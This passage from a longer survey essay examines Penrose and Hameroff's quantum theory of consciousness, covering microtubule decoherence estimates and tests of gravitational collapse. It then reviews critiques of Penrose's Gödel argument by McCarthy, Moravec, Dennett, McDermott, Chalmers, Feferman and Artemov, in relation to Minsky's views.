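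Hagan and colleagues objected that this was not their theory. Theirs puts each tubulin molecule in a superposition of two shapes, with the atomic nuclei displaced by about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times less than Tegmark's separation. They also replaced the kink's net charge with the weaker electric effect of a dipole, which has a positive and a negative end. Their corrected time was 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They got 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds by assuming that the cell's energy supply keeps the surrounding water ordered and that a gel of the protein actin adds further shielding.

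Other calculations are less favourable. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10⁻⁹ seconds for interactions with ions and only 10⁻¹⁶ for interactions with dipoles. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) supports Tegmark's conclusion that the times are far too short for thought.

The collapse formula shows how much depends on these numbers. By Hagan and colleagues' figures, a neuron contains about ten million tubulins, so a brain of a hundred billion neurons has about 10¹⁸. For gravity to collapse the superposition within Tegmark's 10⁻¹³ seconds, the superposition would have to include about 5 × 10²¹ tubulins, thousands of times more than the brain has. With 10⁻⁴ seconds available, it would have to span about five million neurons, if 10% of the tubulins in each took part, as Hagan and colleagues assume. The theory therefore fails if Tegmark is even roughly right, and if the first correction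 is right, it has to assume an enormous superposition shared among neurons.

Recent experiments have given Hameroff some encouragement. In 2024 a team including Majed Chergui reported superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively, in large networks of the amino acid tryptophan in proteins. Tubulin contains tryptophan, and the effect survived at ordinary temperatures. This is good evidence against the claim that warm, wet tissue rules out all collective quantum effects. But the finding concerns ultraviolet light and does not show that superposed protein shapes last for milliseconds.

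In 2024, Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilizes microtubules. Under the anaesthetic isoflurane, the treated rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of turning themselves upright. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia. It is weak evidence for the quantum theory, because microtubules also carry materials around neurons, and the drug could have affected the brain through that ordinary chemistry. Either explanation is compatible with Minsky's view.

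### Does gravity cause collapse?

Physicists have also tested gravitational collapse outside the brain. Diósi developed the formula into a full theory in which random noise causes the collapses. The noise also jostles charged particles, which should give off faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, where the rock overhead blocks most cosmic rays.

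The amount of radiation depends on how widely the theory spreads out the mass of each nucleus. If nuclei were points, E would be infinite and every collapse would be instantaneous. Penrose proposed using the quantum spread of a nucleus's position, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the germanium crystal. The detector recorded 576 events in the relevant range in about 62 days, compared with the 506 the team expected from known radioactivity. With Penrose's width, their formula gives about 140,000 extra events. To fit the data, the width must be at least eleven times larger, and results from the XENONnT dark-matter detector have since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

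This refutes the combination of Diósi's noise with Penrose's width. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and members of the Gran Sasso team, stress that it does not test Penrose's collapse time. Penrose never specified a noise or any other detailed dynamics, and his argument alone predicts no radiation.

His width does pose a problem for the 500-millisecond estimate, which treats nuclei as compact balls a few femtometres across. If nuclei in tubulin have a spread like those in germanium, E falls at least a thousandfold. A billion tubulins would then take several minutes to collapse, and the theory would need at least a thousand times as many for collapse to be fast enough for thought.

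### What would count against Penrose or Minsky

A direct test of objective reduction would put a fairly heavy object in a superposition and measure how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror, but isolating it well enough remains very difficult. If the superposition clearly outlasted Penrose's predicted lifetime of ħ/E, his version of objective reduction would be wrong, and he would lose his candidate for non-computable physics. Rapid decoherence in microtubules would rule out only Hameroff's site. Penrose could look for another, and the Gödel argument would be unaffected.

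If quantum states collapsed at the time Penrose predicts, that would strongly support his physics but would not count against Minsky, since the outcomes might still be random. Refuting Minsky's view that the brain is a machine would require showing that the outcomes are non-computable and that human thinking depends on them. Measurements alone could not show this, because for any finite list of results there is a program that prints it. Physicists would first need a theory with non-computable laws that they had good independent reasons to accept.

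Minsky's account of consciousness is hard to test for a different reason. He never settled on a list of the mechanisms involved. If engineers built a machine with all the ones he named and it still couldn't do something conscious people can, his defenders could always say that the engineers had left one out.

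## How other AI researchers, philosophers and logicians answered Penrose

Few people read Minsky's objections, but many other critics answered Penrose in print. Reviews of the first book began appearing in 1989, and the journal *Psyche* published nine reviews of the second in 1995. Penrose (1996) observed in his reply that most of the reviewers' specific criticisms concerned the logic and almost none concerned the biology. The critics largely agreed that the Gödel argument fails but disagreed about which premise to deny.

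### Can a machine step outside its own system?

John McCarthy, who created Lisp and gave artificial intelligence its name, thought Penrose wrongly confined machines to a single set of axioms. In a draft review of *The Emperor's New Mind*, McCarthy (1989) pointed out that a one-line Lisp program can construct a system's Gödel sentence from a formal definition of its proofs. He imagined a dialogue in which Penrose asks a program which system it uses, so that Penrose can name a true sentence it can't prove. The program offers to do the same for Penrose's system. When Penrose answers that he uses no fixed system, the program says it can use any system he likes, and compares his challenge to making it go first in a contest to name the largest number.

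McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, took this exchange further. A robot can keep adding new Gödel sentences to its axioms, and after infinitely many additions it can pool the results and start again. Transfinite ordinals number these stages. A defender of Penrose can reply that the robot's program limits which ordinals it can reach, and that a person can find the limit by inspecting the program. But the person then needs a notation for that ordinal and a proof that the notation describes an ordinal, and it is unclear which axioms the proof may use. McCarthy found it implausible that human thought outside this area of logic depends on anything so technical.

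The mathematics supports neither side. As Feferman explained, Turing showed in 1939 that the process eventually proves every true statement that a given computation never halts, if it continues through all the ordinals a computer can describe. No algorithm can carry out the whole process, but there is no evidence that people can either.

McCarthy's robot has the same weakness as Minsky's theory-producing machine, because it still has its own Gödel sentence if it is sound. To get around this, McCarthy argued that Penrose relied on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, but did not allow machines to use it. Mathematicians came to accept the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections of sets, by informal reasoning of this kind. A machine that reasons this way can be wrong, and Minsky wanted machines to have that freedom.

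The robotics researcher Hans Moravec argued that people are also subject to Gödel sentences. *Shadows of the Mind* contains a dialogue in which a robot, certain that its fellow robots never make mathematical mistakes, loses its mind when its maker describes a truth that the robots cannot certify. Moravec wrote a satirical sequel in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). In it, the robot was only playing along, and it presents Penrose with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." Penrose would be making a mistake if he believed it, so he cannot consistently agree that it is true, but the robot can see that it is. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a similar sentence about Lucas.

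Penrose called this a travesty of his argument, which concerns the methods mathematicians share rather than one person's beliefs. He also noted the resemblance to "This sentence is false." He is right that Moravec's sentence is not a statement of arithmetic, but *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough, 1995) makes a similar point with less wordplay. In its example, probes in a person's brain switch on a "yes" light or a "no" light, depending on what the person believes. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" Whichever answer the person believes is wrong. If the person believes neither, no light flashes, so the correct answer is "no", and everyone else in the room can know it. Thinking harder would not help the person, so the inability to assert a truth that others can see is not a sign of poor understanding.

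Of Penrose's critics, Moravec came closest to Minsky in valuing inconsistency. His example was Herbert Gelernter's 1950s geometry program, which tested each proposition on a numerically drawn diagram before trying to prove it. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths unequal, so the diagrams contradicted the axioms, but the diagrams still made the program much better at finding proofs.

### Success without a guarantee

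Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, thought Penrose had confused what an algorithm does with what someone can prove it will do. Chess is finite, so a program could in principle examine every possible game, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Probably no practical algorithm guarantees checkmate. Good chess programs still win almost every time, using algorithms that only guarantee legal play. Similarly, a brain could run an algorithm for staying alive that also happens to be very good at recognizing mathematical truths. Dennett agreed with Minsky that fallible methods are enough, but his argument didn't rely on any claim about self-reference or inconsistency.

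In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, McDermott wrote that AI was not threatened by mathematicians' lack of an algorithm they could know to be sound. Mathematicians had accepted Kempe's faulty proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years, and McDermott saw no reason to believe that any other period was free of such errors.

He also explained how a computer can tolerate a contradiction. In almost all formal logics, a single contradiction makes it possible to prove any statement. But a programmer can write a program that answers "P and not P" to every statement P, and then change it so that it answers "False" to "The earth is flat." The remaining contradictions do not affect that answer. So a machine can risk inconsistency, as Minsky wanted, without accepting every statement as true.

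McDermott found one of Penrose's technical arguments ingenious, and it limits Minsky's answer. Suppose a fallible procedure corrects all its mistakes by a deadline that a computer can calculate from the length of the problem. A second program can wait for each deadline and keep only the answers that survive. This program is sound, so by Gödel's theorem there is a truth it misses. A fallible procedure therefore doesn't escape the theorem if it corrects all its mistakes on a computable schedule. To use this result against human mathematicians, however, someone would have to simulate the whole mathematical community and its surroundings and prove that the simulation always meets its deadlines, which McDermott doubted anyone could do.

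In *The emperor's real mind*, Sloman (1992), a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, objected to Penrose's focus on algorithms. He thought intelligence depends more on a system's architecture than on any algorithm. He distinguished eight versions of strong AI and thought the ones Penrose attacked were too strong to be worth defending, though weaker ones also had problems. He called the existing concept of consciousness too vague and muddled for science, a view close to Minsky's idea of a suitcase word, and expected a classification of mental states and processes to replace it.

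McDermott sketched a theory of consciousness that he took from Minsky and Dennett. In this theory, a system becomes conscious when it needs a model of itself as something that acts, and this model describes the system as having free will and sensations. He admitted that the theory did not yet explain what, other than an outside observer's interpretation, makes part of a computer a model of something.

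### Could people recognize their own program?

Chalmers and others granted that mathematicians might be sound, but denied that they could know that the program they run is sound. Penrose had argued that if a sound formal system captured their reasoning, they could check its axioms and rules one by one, since they would hardly rely on a rule they found dubious. Chalmers objected that a simulation of a brain has no neat list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert the simulation into a formal system, but a single rule may then be as complicated as the whole simulation. People could follow such a rule all their lives and still not be able to tell that it was valid when they saw it written down.

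The philosopher Hilary Putnam made much the same objection more harshly. Penrose had considered programs simple enough to understand and programs too long to write down. Putnam pointed out that a program the size of a telephone directory could fit neither description, because people could write it down but not understand it. He considered this omission a plain mathematical fallacy, not a philosophical disagreement. The gap is real, but "fallacy" is too strong if Penrose was not offering a proof at this point. Penrose replied that he had meant to show only that such a program was far-fetched, not logically impossible.

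Unlike Minsky's objection, this one survives Penrose's appeal to ideal mathematicians, since even they might be unable to recognize the program.

### Feferman's corrections

Feferman went through the logic of *Shadows of the Mind* in detail and found a series of mistakes. The most important concerned omega-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency. It rules out a system that proves "some number has this property" and also proves, for each number separately, that it lacks the property. The statement that a system is omega-consistent is more complex than a statement like "this computation never halts", but Penrose had written that they were of the same simple type.

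Penrose also claimed that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to it always produces another consistent system. Feferman's counterexample was ordinary arithmetic with the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" added. This system is consistent because arithmetic cannot refute the axiom. But adding its Gödel sentence amounts to adding that the system is consistent, which implies that arithmetic is consistent and so contradicts the axiom.

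Feferman thought that these errors should make readers cautious, but that correcting them would not affect Penrose's main case. Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings.

Feferman also disagreed with Minsky. He considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but the Gödel argument did not strengthen that conviction. His reason was that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, not by generating proofs mechanically until one fits. But AI systems now also find proofs without exhaustive search.

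### Penrose's second argument

The arguments so far depend on whether mathematicians could recognize the soundness of a system by examining it. *Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument that avoids this question. Let F be any formal system, and let "I am F" mean that F contains every method of mathematical proof available to the speaker. A mathematician then reasons as follows:

1. She supposes that she is F.
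2. She knows that her own methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added statement "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′, called G(F′), is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But she has just established G(F′) using only her own methods and the supposition that she is F. Those are exactly the resources of F′, so F′ can prove G(F′).
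6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so she is not F. The same reasoning works for any other system.

She never has to examine F or know that it describes her. Chalmers drew the narrower conclusion that she could not *know* she was F, which would still prevent scientists from ever discovering the program behind human mathematics. Penrose insisted that merely supposing she is F produces the contradiction, so she cannot be F at all.

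Penrose regarded this argument as the central new one in the book and was surprised that Chalmers was the only one of the nine reviewers to address it. Chalmers thought it deserved more attention than the first argument, but that Penrose had buried it too deeply. McDermott and Moravec discussed the dialogue with the robot, where Penrose had summarized the argument, but neither answered the argument itself.

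### Chalmers's diagnosis

Chalmers found the fault in step 2, where the mathematician knows that she is sound. With help from McCullough, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction without any mention of F. Let B(S) mean that a reasoner believes the statement S with complete certainty. Suppose the reasoner knows ordinary arithmetic and also meets these conditions:

- If she can establish S, she can establish B(S).
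- She knows that if she believes S and believes that S implies T, she also believes T.
- She knows that if she believes S, she believes that she believes it.
- She is certain that she never believes a contradiction.

Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is true exactly when she does not believe G. She can reason that if she believed G, she would believe both that she believed it and, because G implies it, that she did not. Since she is certain that she never believes a contradiction, she concludes that she does not believe G. That makes G true, so she now believes it, and she has contradicted herself.

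This derivation does not require her beliefs to come from a computation. Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may be sound but cannot be completely certain that they are.

McCullough argued that if scientists ever had a mathematical theory of the brain, computable or not, they could use it to define which statements a person would find certain, and then construct a sentence like G for that person. Penrose's reasoning would therefore rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including one based on the new physics he hoped for.

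### Penrose's reply, and Minsky's objection

Penrose answered by restricting the mathematician's assertions to what he called P-sentences, statements that some particular computation never halts. He imagined a being that asserts all the true P-sentences and no others, which no computer can do. The being can privately reflect that it is always right without contradiction, because its version of G is not a P-sentence and so the being never has to assert it.

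A computer's assertions are the output of a computation, so for it G amounts to "this computation never prints G", which *is* a P-sentence. A non-computable being could therefore trust itself without inconsistency in circumstances where a computer could not, which gives Penrose a real answer to the claim that computability makes no difference.

But this doesn't show that human mathematicians are entitled to such trust. Penrose said that the whole point of mathematical proof is to instil belief, but even a very strong belief can fall short of certainty. His restriction also causes a problem for step 2. If people are non-computable, "my methods are sound" is not a P-sentence when a person says it, so the restriction doesn't allow it to count as unassailable. Yet the mathematician has to be certain of it to be certain of G(F′).

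Minsky's objection also applies to the second argument, though he made it before Penrose published that argument. If the mathematician's methods are unsound, F′ may be unsound too, and she is not justified in concluding that G(F′) is true. If F′ is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including G(F′), which is then false. Chalmers's diagnosis is the better reply because it applies even to an ideal mathematician who never makes a mistake.

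### Expert opinion now

Most specialists still think the Gödel argument fails. The philosopher Raatikainen names Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Feferman and Stewart Shapiro among those who have found such arguments flawed. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse". Gödel was more cautious than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Koellner also stresses that Gödel did not claim his theorems show the mind cannot be mechanized.

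The philosopher John Burgess observed that there is less agreement about where the mistake in Penrose's argument lies. This doesn't help Penrose much, because the argument needs several premises and fails if any one of them is false. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) says a core objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Among the critics, it cites Chalmers, as well as Ford, Hayes and LaForte, who wrote *Why Gödel's theorem cannot refute computationalism* (1999). This objection is closer to Chalmers's than to Minsky's.

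Penrose has also had sympathetic readers. He said he knew many people who found the simple version of his argument very persuasive, and that some of them thought the long defence in *Shadows of the Mind* had weakened it. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) presents his case favourably and notes that he gave the opening public address at the 2006 Gödel centenary conference in Vienna. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) tries to repair and improve his argument. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, include the Gödel argument among 14 challenges to digital consciousness and do not take sides. They class it with the challenges that, if correct, would make a conscious digital computer strictly impossible.

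*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) challenges the idea that a machine cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel proved that arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove the formula "no number is the number of a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov argues that this formula is a stronger claim than consistency. In some interpretations of the axioms, it also covers extra, infinitely large "numbers" that do not correspond to real proofs.

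Artemov replaces the formula with an endless series of statements, one for each ordinary number n, that n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1. Arithmetic can prove that a certain program, given any n, produces a proof of the corresponding statement. If n is the number of a derivation, the program finds how complex the derivation's formulas are. It then uses a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity to show that every line is true, so the derivation cannot end in 0 = 1.

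Artemov overstates this result when he concludes that it dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument. He agrees that arithmetic cannot prove Gödel's single formula, and Penrose needs only one truth that the system cannot prove. The result does undermine the popular claim that machines have no way to verify their own consistency.

Penrose could also find support in Artemov's method. A trivial program passes the same formal test, because if n really is the number of a proof of 0 = 1, the program derives the required statement from that contradiction. Artemov excludes such programs by requiring a genuine informal proof behind the program, and Penrose could say that recognizing a genuine proof takes understanding. Artemov answers that the traditional approach relies on the same kind of judgment, because logicians must also decide informally which formula expresses consistency.
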